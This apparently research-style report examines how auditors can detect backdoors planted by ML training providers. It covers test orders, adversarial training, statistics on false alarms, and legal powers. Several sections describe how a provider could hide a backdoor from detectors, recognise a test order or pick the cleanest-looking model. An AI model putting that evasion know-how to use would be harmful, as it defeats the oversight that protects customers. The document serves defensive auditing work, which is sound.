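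The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. One trigger was a 3×3-pixel checkerboard, and another was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. The experiments included both adversarial training that changes pixel values and spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly.

| Trigger | Training | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
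| Checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Pixel values, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Pixel values, 16/255 | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Checkerboard | Spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Hello Kitty | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Hello Kitty | Pixel values, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

When Gao and colleagues put the checkerboard only on correctly labelled images, increasing the budget up to 12/255 made the backdoor stronger, which agrees with the earlier finding. The backdoor disappeared only at a budget that reduced the model's accuracy by about a quarter. Spatial training removed it with a much smaller loss of accuracy, probably because moving the pixels distorts the checkerboard.

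The Hello Kitty backdoor almost disappeared at 4/255, one of the two budgets in the audit experiments. Random noise that reduced accuracy by a similar amount left the backdoor working 57 percent of the time, so the alterations did more than blur the picture.

In a longer version of the study, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) say the earlier finding that adversarial training strengthens backdoors is incomplete because it ignored the effect of the budget. They also tested more triggers. A faint wave pattern across the whole image survived until the budget reached 12/255, while slight warping of the image was easy to remove with either kind of training.

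It is hard to predict from the budget alone which triggers will survive, because adversarial training can remove a trigger that changes the image by more than the budget allows. In the longer study, the Hello Kitty trigger made up 10 percent of the blended image, so it could change a pixel value by up to about 25/255. Adversarial training removed it with a budget less than a sixth as large.

This creates a problem for the audit test even if the provider doesn't recognise the auditor. Suppose a provider adds the Hello Kitty trigger to every customer's training data. A customer who orders ordinary training receives a model in which the backdoor almost always works, while an auditor who asks for adversarial training at 4/255 receives one in which it works less than 5 percent of the time. The auditor may judge this model clean and be almost right, but the verdict would be badly misleading about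 the models other customers receive.

The foreign-category backdoors survived at both 4/255 and 8/255, so the request is reasonable for the kind of backdoor that Berta and colleagues wanted to detect. They didn't test larger budgets or spatial training. Semantic triggers within a class, such as green cars or racing stripes, usually change the image by much more than 8/255, so they may survive too. The Hello Kitty result shows that they might not.

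Before requesting a model, an auditor can check whether adversarial training removes the kinds of backdoor it wants to detect. It can train models with each kind, using both ordinary and adversarial training, and compare the attack success rates. If adversarial training removes one kind, the auditor should look for that kind in an ordinarily trained model instead.

The safest approach is to order one model of each kind. The ordinary model is the kind most customers would receive, and the auditor can examine it with pattern detectors as well as the distance test. The adversarially trained model gives the auditor another, possibly better, chance to find a semantic backdoor. Ordering both requires a second reference pool, but an ordinary pool takes much less compute to train than an adversarial one.

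## What happens if the provider knows about the test?

A provider that recognises the test order can train that model without a backdoor and keep poisoning other customers' models. If it knows only the auditor's method, it can't tell which customer is the auditor, so it has to hide the backdoor in every model it poisons, and the auditor may still find it.

### Hiding the backdoor from the detector

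Berta and colleagues tested how well a provider could hide a backdoor if it knew exactly how the auditor would compare the models. They trained poisoned models to imitate a clean model, at five strengths of concealment. For each strength, they trained 14 models on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 14 on Imagenette with a budget of 4/255.

Stronger concealment made the backdoor harder to activate. At the strongest setting, the inverted inputs for the poisoned "horse" class also looked less like fruit. A provider therefore has to give up some of the backdoor's reliability to make it harder to find.

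For their main comparison, Berta and colleagues counted only models with an attack success rate of at least 0.25, because a backdoor that rarely works is less of a threat. This cut-off may make the detector look better than it is. Chance is 0.10 with ten classes, so a backdoor with a success rate of 0.20 still has some effect. A provider could try its trigger pictures on the finished model and use only the ones that work.

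Inverted inputs, which the auditor generates from the returned model, were the most robust to concealment. Against the strongest concealment, they clearly outperformed the other distance test sets at minimum success rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. This may be because the provider can make its model behave like a clean one on the agreed pictures, while the auditor uses inversion to search for pictures unlike those.

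The auditor can set the test's threshold without knowing how strongly the provider has hidden the backdoor. Berta and colleagues set the threshold with one kind of poisoned model and applied it to another, and the test did badly in only a few combinations. When the test used inverted inputs and the standard deviation, even a reference pool of ordinary poisoned models gave a reliable threshold.

A later experiment represented the provider with a more realistic set of 50 Imagenette models. Of these, 25 were clean, ten had ordinary backdoors and 15 had concealed ones. The auditor's pool had 180 models, half of them poisoned, and included both kinds of backdoor.

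| Detector | J | Correct verdicts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance test, inverted inputs | 0.72 | 43 |
| Distance test, test images | 0.48 | 37 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) | 0.28 | 32 |
| Ex-Ray, better version | 0.08 | 27 |
| K-Arm | 0.00 | 25 |

Without concealment, test images did better than inverted inputs on the same dataset at the same budget, so the auditor's choice between them depends on whether it expects the provider to evade the test. The auditor doesn't need a large pool of models. With random pools of 28, J averaged 0.68 for inverted inputs and 0.39 for test images.

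ULP, the classifier that learns from many example models, was at a disadvantage because it assumes that the provider uses the same trigger pattern as the auditor's examples. The results may also overstate how well the distance test works, since the 15 concealed models came from the three weaker settings.

All the models in these experiments had adversarial training. Nobody has shown that a concealed backdoor is easier to find after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Such evidence would be a strong reason to request adversarial training.

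Berta and colleagues describe their evasion method as a best effort and accept that someone may discover a better one. They designed both the detector and the attack on it, so an independent team might well find weaknesses they missed.

A provider might also exploit the randomness of training. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes how a developer can search through many models and show the auditor a favourable one. Repeating the training with the same code and data wouldn't reveal this, because the developer selected the model without altering it. In a test order, the provider could train several poisoned models and return the one that looks cleanest. The experiments on concealment didn't include this tactic. The auditor could give the provider fewer models to choose from by fixing the random seed in the training recipe.

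### Recognising a test

Companies have evaded regulators' tests before. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software in about 482,000 diesel cars that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, inputs that closely matched the federal test procedure.

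An auditor who orders a CIFAR-10 classifier with the exact recipe from the published study would make a similar mistake, because a provider could recognise the order as a test from the dataset and settings, without knowing anything about the customer.

Uber evaded city enforcement by identifying officials' rider accounts. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that the company had tagged 17 accounts, at least 16 of which belonged to government officials. In December 2014, Uber used its Greyball software to deny 29 ride requests from the city's enforcement officers. One officer booked four rides in half an hour, and the driver cancelled each time. The city did not learn of the software until March 2017, when a newspaper reported it.

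When Uber refused the officers, they could tell something was wrong because no ride came. A provider that recognises a test order would instead deliver a working, honestly trained model, so the auditor would have no such sign.

A regulator can also give itself away by repeating its searches. A Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025) describes how Meta dealt with fraudulent advertisements in Japan. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people most often used to find such advertisements in Meta's public ad library, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted what they found. Internal documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a Meta spokesperson denied that this was for show and said the removals were genuine enforcement.

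*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) shows that a company that knows what an auditor will ask may need to change very few answers to deceive the auditor. In the paper's example, an auditor sends a model 400 questions, half about each of two groups, to check whether it treats the groups equally. The company can hide an excess disparity of one percentage point by changing two answers.

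One proposal is to make the company answer a much larger set of questions and use cryptography to hide which answers the auditor reads. This would be expensive for an auditor of training services, because every decoy would be a complete training job. But real customers' orders already serve as decoys if the test order resembles them.

Godinot and colleagues also calculate the chance of catching a company that falsifies some answers, if the auditor includes questions whose true answers it already knows. Their formula can be adapted to test orders. Let $s$ be the share of jobs that the provider poisons, $q$ the chance that it fails to recognise a test order, and $k$ the number of orders. If the detector makes no errors, the chance of catching the provider at least once is

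$$1-(1-qs)^k$$

Suppose the provider poisons one in ten of the jobs it doesn't recognise as tests, and the auditor places ten orders. The chance that at least one order is poisoned is 65 percent if the provider never recognises a test, 40 percent if it recognises half of them, and zero if it recognises them all. This assumes the orders are independent. If they all use the same dataset or payment account, the provider may recognise either all of them or none, and extra orders add little.

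### Keeping the order secret

The auditor needs a customer the provider will believe is genuine, ideally an existing company with its own history of buying computing services. Berta and colleagues suggest subcontractors, but the provider will come to recognise one that only orders audit jobs. The customer should also be worth attacking. A provider that wants a backdoor in bank or car software has little reason to poison a model for a hobbyist, so a hobbyist's order would reveal very little.

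The task should look like something this customer would pay for. But the test has worked best on public research datasets, which few businesses would order a model for, and it was much less accurate on dog breeds and faces. An auditor who collects a private dataset should therefore train the reference pool on it and confirm that the test works before placing an order.

The auditor also needs to keep its reference models secret from the provider. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Godinot et al., 2025) argues that an auditor can detect manipulated answers only if it knows in advance what answers to expect and the company doesn't know exactly what those expectations are. In a test order, the expectations come from the pool of reference models. A provider that obtained the pool could check a poisoned model against it before returning the model.

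An auditor should stop using a dataset once a provider has linked it to an audit. Even before that, sending the same pictures to one provider under two names is risky, because the provider can compare the datasets it receives. Using the same dataset with different providers is safer, unless they share information.

Legal action could also expose the dataset. The European Union (2024) rules on market surveillance, which cover the safety and compliance of products, require an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides. A provider accused of planting a backdoor would therefore probably learn which order was the test, and perhaps how the auditor reached the verdict.

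A request for adversarial training may make the provider suspicious. Adversarial training takes much more computation and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, so most customers have little reason to want it. There seem to be no figures on how many customers request it. A provider that has read the study could treat every such request as a possible test.

A good cover story would help conceal the test. A company whose users try to fool its classifier, for example by altering banned pictures to get them past a filter, has an obvious reason to ask for adversarial training. The request may also become more common as regulation takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks among the risks that the rules for high-risk AI systems address. It postponed those rules to December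 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

A provider's suspicion can benefit some customers. If the provider trains honestly whenever it is asked for adversarial training, everyone who asks for it gets a clean model. Berta and colleagues advise announcing publicly that such tests take place, which could have this effect but also makes providers more likely to recognize a test. Customers who order ordinary training would still be at risk, which is another reason to order ordinarily trained models as well, under separate identities.

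Auditors could also examine models the provider has already made for real customers. Portland used a similar approach to check whether Uber and Lyft were still evading inspections. Officers compared drivers they had ordered through the apps with drivers they approached on foot at the airport, where the companies couldn't choose whom to send. The results didn't differ much, but the Portland Bureau of Transportation cautioned that this didn't prove the companies had stopped.

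A real customer could give the auditor its model, data and training recipe after delivery. The provider would have had no test order to recognise, and couldn't go back and train the model honestly. The auditor would need a new reference pool for that customer's task, and the test might not work well on that task. Even so, a backdoor in such a model would matter much more than one in a model nobody planned to use.

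### Legal powers

A private auditor can usually buy a training job like any other customer, subject to the provider's terms. A public authority needs a legal basis, especially if it uses a false identity.

Article 9(3)(d) of the European Union's consumer protection regulation lets authorities make covert test purchases, but a training service sold only to businesses mostly falls outside it, because a business is not a consumer. They must also be looking for a breach of one of the laws listed in the regulation's annex. In the September 2025 version, these include the rules on unfair commercial practices, digital content and access to data, but not the AI Act.

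The market surveillance rules are more promising. Article 14(4) of the European Union regulation lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections, acquire product samples under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them. But these powers apply to products, and it isn't clear that a model trained to a customer's order would count as one before the customer sells or uses it.

The 2026 amendment gave the same powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems. Under *Article 75a* of the EU AI Act, the office can enter business premises, examine and copy data, and question staff. It can also order a company to give access to its AI systems and to keep relevant data and documents. When the office inspects a company, it must state the inspection's subject and purpose, and it must notify the company when it opens an investigation. But it can use its powers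 before opening an investigation, so a covert purchase seems possible.

An announced inspection can still be useful because it can cover jobs the provider has already finished. Training data and logs from a real customer's job might show pictures that the customer never supplied. But a dishonest provider may have already deleted those records, and requiring it to keep records can't bring them back.

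The AI Office has jurisdiction over only some systems, though. Under the European Union regulation, these are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally oversee a small image classifier made for a customer.

Under the AI Act, "provider" can also mean a company that has an AI system developed and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The customer could therefore be the legal provider, and many of the duties would then fall on the victim of the backdoor rather than on the company that planted it. An authority would need to establish which duties the training company itself had broken.

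Payment can be another obstacle. In *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, the Dutch Ministry of Finance complained that conflicting EU laws sometimes prevented Dutch authorities from making online test purchases under a cover identity. It suggested amending the anti-money-laundering rules that require payments to identify the payer. A subcontractor that pays in its own name may avoid this problem.

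### What secrecy does to the cost

The auditor can reuse its expensive reference pool only until a provider discovers the task, so the cost of each test depends on how many orders the auditor can place before then.

Suppose the pool costs as much as 100 ordinary training runs, in line with the estimate from Berta and colleagues. Spread over 28 models, that is about four runs per model, so each adversarially trained test order would cost about the same, ignoring the provider's profit.

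| Orders before the task is exposed | Average cost per order, in ordinary training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 104 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 |

For a small image classifier, a public authority could probably afford even the first row. The expense would be much harder to justify for a large model, especially if the auditor needed a new task for every order. The authority would also have to pay experts to design the task and build the pool.

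An authority may be able to recover some of this money. The European Union lets member states authorise their market surveillance authorities to reclaim the full cost of their work, including testing, from companies that break the rules. The AI Office has a similar right under the EU AI Act. Neither can charge a company that complied, so the authority would pay in full for every test that comes back clean, including those the provider recognised.

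## What causes false alarms and misses, and how much should one result count?

An alarm means that the returned model differs from models trained according to the recipe. A backdoor can cause this, but so can training too briefly or entering a wrong setting. A miss happens when a backdoor changes the model's outputs less than the auditor's own examples did. How much one result should count also depends on how many providers are dishonest. If very few are, most alarms will be false, even with an accurate test.

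### Mistakes and shortcuts by the provider

Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could easily give a false alarm if a provider trained for fewer passes through the data to save money, or carelessly ignored part of the instructions. They add that this isn't necessarily a flaw, because such practices also harm customers. An authority may well want to know if a provider charges for 100 passes and delivers 60. But this is much less serious than planting a backdoor, and the auditor can't tell from the distance alone which of them occurred.

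The clean models in the pool differ only in their random seeds, so the threshold allows only for random variation. That allowance probably covers differences in hardware, which Srivastava and colleagues found to matter less than the order of the data. Software differences are more of a problem because two libraries may have different default values for a setting that the recipe doesn't mention. A provider could therefore follow every written instruction and still train a noticeably different model.

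Asking for adversarial training probably increases the risk. It adds settings that a provider can get wrong, such as the perturbation budget and the number of PGD steps, and it gives the provider more reason to do less computation than requested. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven passes through the network, ten to alter the images and one to adjust the weights. Using only three steps would take about four passes and save almost two-thirds of the computation.

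Khilar measured this kind of error in the detector for fine-tuned language models, which looks for traces of a trigger in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. The threshold was the highest score among clean models set aside to calibrate it, all trained with the same recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so both were false alarms.

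Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them reduced the false alarms from two in six clean models to none. The detector still caught every backdoored model in the experiment.

The audit test already has a little of this protection, because the cosine distance does not depend on how confident a model is overall. But stopping training early may also change which class a model ranks second, which raises the distance. There seem to be no published results on the audit test scores of clean models that were badly trained.

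### Training imperfect models for comparison

An auditor can check whether training mistakes cause false alarms by deliberately training some clean models badly. One might get half the agreed passes, another a quarter of the learning rate, another three PGD steps instead of ten, and another an older version of the software. The auditor then scores each against the properly trained clean models. If they all fall below the threshold, these mistakes are unlikely to cause a false alarm. Training three models for each of the four mistakes would add 12 to the usual pool of 28.

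It may seem natural to count the careless models as clean when setting the threshold, but this can backfire. In the invented pool used earlier to explain the threshold, four clean models scored 0.10, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16, four poisoned ones scored 0.15, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30, and the threshold was 0.19. Suppose the auditor adds a careless clean model that scores 0.24. We might expect the threshold to rise, but it falls to 0.14:

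| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.19 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.55 |
| 0.245 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

With five clean models instead of four, each false alarm lowers J by less, so the auditor accepts one more false alarm to avoid a miss. This makes the test harsher on honest providers, whom the extra model was meant to protect.

It is better to keep the careless models in a separate group and use them to interpret an alarm. If the returned model is closest to the models trained for half the agreed passes, a shortcut is a likely explanation. The auditor should also train some poisoned models with the same mistakes, because a provider can be both careless and dishonest.

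### Backdoors unlike the auditor's examples

A provider can choose from an unlimited range of foreign categories, and Berta and colleagues accept that they could test only a few. A real provider might use X-rays or pages of text, and it isn't known whether these would change a classifier's outputs as much as fruit does.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that any detector that doesn't know the attacker's method does no better than a coin toss on at least one combination of clean data and backdoor. This is true even if the detector can see the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. The proof assumes that the data can take infinitely many values. Real images have a finite number of possible values, but the number is so large that the conclusion is the same in practice.

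A useful detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attacker. In the audit test, the poisoned half of the reference pool supplies that assumption. The theorem doesn't rule out good results on the backdoors that providers are likely to use.

Pichler and colleagues also give a limit for a detector that does know the attacker's method:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

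Here $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned examples in the training set. $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$ is the total variation distance between clean and backdoor examples, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. With 50 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.01, the detector must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Pictures of fruit hardly overlap with pictures of horses, so for the fruit backdoor the distance is close to 1 and the lower limit on the error rate is close to zero. The formula therefore doesn't rule out detecting foreign categories, but it also doesn't show that an auditor who sees only the finished model will succeed.

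### Weak and unusually intense poisoning

The strength of the poisoning matters as well as the trigger. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on text classifiers with backdoors of different intensities:

| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Attack success reached 70% |
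| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes |

Two of the three detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, and the third is a classifier trained on weight statistics from clean and backdoored models. Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them.

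The effect was especially large for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The classifier detected 77 percent of its backdoors after moderate training, 17 percent after conservative training and 7 percent after aggressive training. The backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time in all three cases. Yan and colleagues explain that aggressive training moves the model's weights far from those of the models used to train the classifier, so the classifier misses the backdoor.

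Aggressive training is probably less of a problem for the audit test, because it should move a model further from the clean ones. The auditor flags any model that is far enough from them, whether or not it resembles the poisoned examples.

Weak poisoning is more worrying. Berta and colleagues added 2,500 foreign pictures to CIFAR-10, about 5 percent of the training data in the ordinary pool. A conservative rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 250 pictures. An auditor can train poisoned models with 1,000, 250 and 50 foreign pictures, and record how often each backdoor works and how high each model scores. This would show the smallest backdoor that the test can reliably find, and the auditor could then state that limit in any clean verdict.

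Yan and colleagues suggest calibrating a detector on backdoored models with a wider range of training intensities. In the audit test, including very weak backdoors would tend to lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. The auditor should leave out the ones that hardly work, because a provider would gain little from them.

A provider can also cause a miss by concealing the backdoor, and the adversarial training the auditor requests can erase some faint triggers.

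### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that trainers of some kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training and that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to some deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power.

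The proofs mean that a clean verdict can't rule out every kind of backdoor, however good the detector is. The backdoors in the proofs respond to slight, specially calculated changes to an input, so the attacker has to alter each input. The proofs don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor triggered by ordinary photographs of fruit.

As a remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and the trainer prove that it used them. They warn that the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The remedy also doesn't help a customer who relies on the provider to choose the training method. An auditor can easily specify the seed in the recipe, but still has to confirm that the provider used it.

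A provider who only adds mislabelled pictures can't lock a backdoor in this way. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. To install one, the attacker has to teach the model to recognise the trigger. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can teach their own model the same way and so reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

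This has limited use at the start of an audit because the auditor has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a backdoor is a different problem from detecting one. The result would be more useful later if the provider's records contained some of the pictures it had added.

### How much a small pool can show

With test images, the auditor made no errors in three of the four adversarially trained pools. Each had only 14 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could still be fairly high. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for a similar problem in medicine, where none of the few patients in a trial has had a certain side effect. If there are no events in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is

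$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 14 clean models all pass, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate is 19 percent. If the true rate were 19 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all 14 passed.

| Clean models, with no false alarms | Upper bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to Khilar's six clean models after rescaling, so that result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

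By the same calculation, an auditor who detects all 14 poisoned models can be 95 percent confident only that the detection rate is at least 81 percent. Berta and colleagues calculated a bound for all 28 verdicts together: J is at least 0.80 for a perfect score and at least 0.58 for 26 correct verdicts. This combined bound is useful for comparing detectors, but an auditor needs the separate false alarm rate to interpret an alarm. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all papers on backdoor defences omit that rate, though Berta and colleagues did report both error rates for the settings they compared.

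Enlarging the pool beyond the smallest sizes hardly improved the detector, but the auditor could use more clean models to measure how often the detector is wrong. Adversarially training one model takes about as much compute as four ordinary training runs, so training 299 would take about as much as 1,200 ordinary runs. This is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large model.

Even then, the bound would apply only to models that differ from the pool in their random seeds. It doesn't account for honest mistakes by providers, so the actual false alarm rate could be higher.

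### How likely a backdoor is after an alarm

Suppose one provider in 100 poisons every model it trains, and an auditor places one order with each of 10,000 providers. To be cautious, the auditor assumes a detection rate of 81 percent and a false alarm rate of 19 percent, the worst rates consistent with a perfect score on a pool of 28.

The auditor catches 81 of the 100 dishonest providers but also raises an alarm about 1,881 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 81 of the 1,962 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about a 4 percent chance of a backdoor.

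Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, gives the general formula for medical screening, where the same problem arises with rare diseases:

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-b)(1-p)}$$

Here $a$ is the true positive rate, $b$ is the true negative rate, and $p$ is the probability of a backdoor before the test.

In the experiment that included concealed backdoors, J was 0.72, with seven errors on 25 clean and 25 poisoned models. If the errors were split evenly between false alarms and misses, the test caught 86 percent of poisoned models and cleared 86 percent of clean ones, and an alarm would mean about a 6 percent chance of a backdoor. The even split is an assumption. The chance would be about 3 percent if all seven errors were false alarms, and about 16 percent if one was a false alarm and six were misses.

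The probability before the test matters even more. The table keeps both rates at 86 percent.

| Probability before the test | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After one clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 6% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 41% | 81% | 2% |
| 50% | 86% | 97% | 14% |

There seems to be no estimate of how many training companies plant backdoors, so nobody knows which row applies to a provider chosen at random. If one provider in 100 is dishonest but poisons only a tenth of its jobs, the first row applies. An auditor acting on a tip from a former employee might reasonably start from one of the last two rows. Balayla similarly argues that a disease's frequency in the general population is the wrong starting point for patients with symptoms.

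### Why a second alarm may add little

Ordering adversarial training a second time can strengthen the evidence. If the probability of a backdoor starts at 1 percent, two independent alarms raise it to 28 percent, and it takes five to pass 95 percent. These figures assume that an honest provider who caused one false alarm is no more likely than any other to cause another.

The results of two tests aren't independent if the provider habitually cuts corners. If it always trains for 60 passes instead of 100, the second model will differ from the pool for the same reason as the first. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* calls this conditional dependence, meaning that the results of two tests agree more or less often than they would by chance.

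Suppose that 14 percent of honest providers cause a false alarm on a single order. If the same providers always do so, they will all cause a second false alarm too, and the second alarm adds almost no evidence of a backdoor. The probability of a backdoor stays at about 6 percent, or falls slightly if the auditor misses some dishonest providers the second time.

A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose that 7 percent of honest providers always cause a false alarm because of their habits, and the rest sometimes cause one at random, for an overall false alarm rate of 14 percent. About 7.5 percent of honest providers would then cause two false alarms in a row, compared with 2 percent if the alarms were independent. After two alarms, the probability of a backdoor would be about 9 percent instead of 28 percent.

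The auditor can also cause repeated false alarms. If its pool happens to produce a threshold that is too low, it will wrongly flag many models, and reusing that pool for the second order will repeat the error.

Balayla advises following a positive result with a different test when one is available. For the second order, the auditor could use another dataset and architecture with a new reference pool, so that errors in the first pool don't carry over. The auditor could also choose a recipe that leaves little to skip, such as short, ordinary training of a small model. A provider who shortens long jobs to save money may well complete a short one as agreed.

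A clean second model doesn't clear the first, because the provider may poison only some jobs or may have recognised the second order.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

The threshold with the highest J isn't always the best one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that choosing it implies a particular ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm, which depends on how rare the condition is. The average cost of errors per order is

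$$p \cdot C_{\text{miss}} \cdot (\text{miss rate}) + (1-p) \cdot C_{\text{alarm}} \cdot (\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ are the costs of one miss and one false alarm. The threshold with the highest J also has the lowest cost if $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}}$ equals $(1-p) \cdot C_{\text{alarm}}$. When one model in 100 is poisoned, this means that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

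In the original invented pool of eight models, the thresholds 0.14 and 0.19 tied with one error each. The lower one flagged one of the four clean models, and the higher one missed one of the four poisoned models. At those rates, 10,000 orders, 100 of them for poisoned models, would produce 2,475 false alarms with the lower threshold or 25 misses with the higher one. The auditor should prefer the lower threshold only if missing one backdoor is worse than 99 false alarms.

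One alarm may be enough evidence for the auditor to spend a few more hours examining the model, but it almost certainly isn't enough for a public accusation. Smits draws a similar distinction in medicine between a positive result that sends someone to a doctor and one that leads to an invasive procedure.

An auditor could therefore set two thresholds, a low one for starting an investigation and a much higher one for treating the distance as serious evidence. But with only 14 clean models, even a threshold above all their scores could have a false alarm rate of 19 percent. A result above any threshold set from so few models would not justify an accusation without other evidence.

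### What to do after an alarm

The auditor should begin with checks that the provider can't see. The easiest is to measure the model's accuracy. In Berta and colleagues' main experiments, poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones, so an unusually inaccurate model suggests poor training. The auditor should also measure accuracy under a PGD attack. If it is near zero, the provider probably skipped the adversarial training.

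Next, the auditor can use the inverted inputs to compute the distance separately for each class. A backdoor in one class should affect that class most, whereas a shortened training run should affect many classes. This expectation is reasonable but not established, and the auditor can check it on models it has poisoned or trained carelessly itself.

A person should then look at the inverted images for the most unusual class. If the images for "horse" look like fruit, the auditor can show the returned model real photographs of fruit. This step is the most valuable because it can directly demonstrate what the statistics only suggest. If the model labels 90 of 100 fruit photographs "horse" and the clean models label about ten of them that way, random variation is not a plausible explanation.

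Clean models also favour certain classes when shown unfamiliar pictures, so the auditor should show the same photographs to every clean model in the pool. If the auditor tries dozens of categories before finding a suspicious one, it should search the clean models just as thoroughly and compare the most extreme results. Finding nothing doesn't clear the provider, because the images may be too vague to suggest the right category.

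If the suspicion remains, the auditor can place a second order under another identity. It should do this before asking for the provider's logs, because that request reveals the audit. Useful records include the number of passes, the settings, the loss during training, saved versions of the weights and hashes of the data. Saved weights are particularly useful because the auditor can rerun parts of the training from them, whereas a provider can easily invent a list of settings.

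A dishonest provider has a good reason to admit to a shortcut in training, since this is a much smaller offence than planting a backdoor. If the provider says it trained for only 60 passes, the auditor can test this excuse by training several clean models for 60 passes and scoring them the same way. If the returned model scores well above all of them, the shortcut doesn't explain the alarm.

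## Can the request expose a backdoor in a model that already exists?

No experiment seems to have shown that the request can expose a backdoor in an existing model. An outside auditor usually lacks the data and training recipe for such a model, so it has no backdoor-free version to compare with the suspect model.

Further training may also weaken a backdoor before the auditor looks for it. In the experiments by Berta and colleagues, the poisoned models were trained on pictures of fruit throughout, so the backdoor survived. If a provider trains a finished model further on clean data with no fruit pictures, the link between fruit and "horse" may fade.

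An auditor who has the weights can avoid this problem by keeping an untouched copy, and can also do much of the work without the provider, especially with image classifiers.

### Making an image classifier robust without retraining it

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made suspect classifiers robust by a method called denoised smoothing. It leaves the classifier's weights alone and changes what happens to a picture before the classifier sees it:

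1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Pass the noisy picture through a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise.
3. Give the result to the suspect classifier and record the class it predicts.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and take the most common class.

If $f$ is the suspect classifier, $D$ the denoiser and $\delta$ the noise, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big)$$

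Small changes to the picture have little effect on $g$ because the added noise is much stronger. This makes the gradients of $g$ easier for a person to read, just as adversarial training makes a model's gradients easier to read.

The auditor next runs PGD on the smoothed classifier, allowing changes large enough to see, and looks at the altered pictures. If the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a coloured patch, spots of similar colours tend to appear. The auditor cuts out a suspicious spot, or makes a patch of the same colour, and pastes it onto other pictures. If the suspect classifier assigns most of them to one class, it probably has a backdoor.

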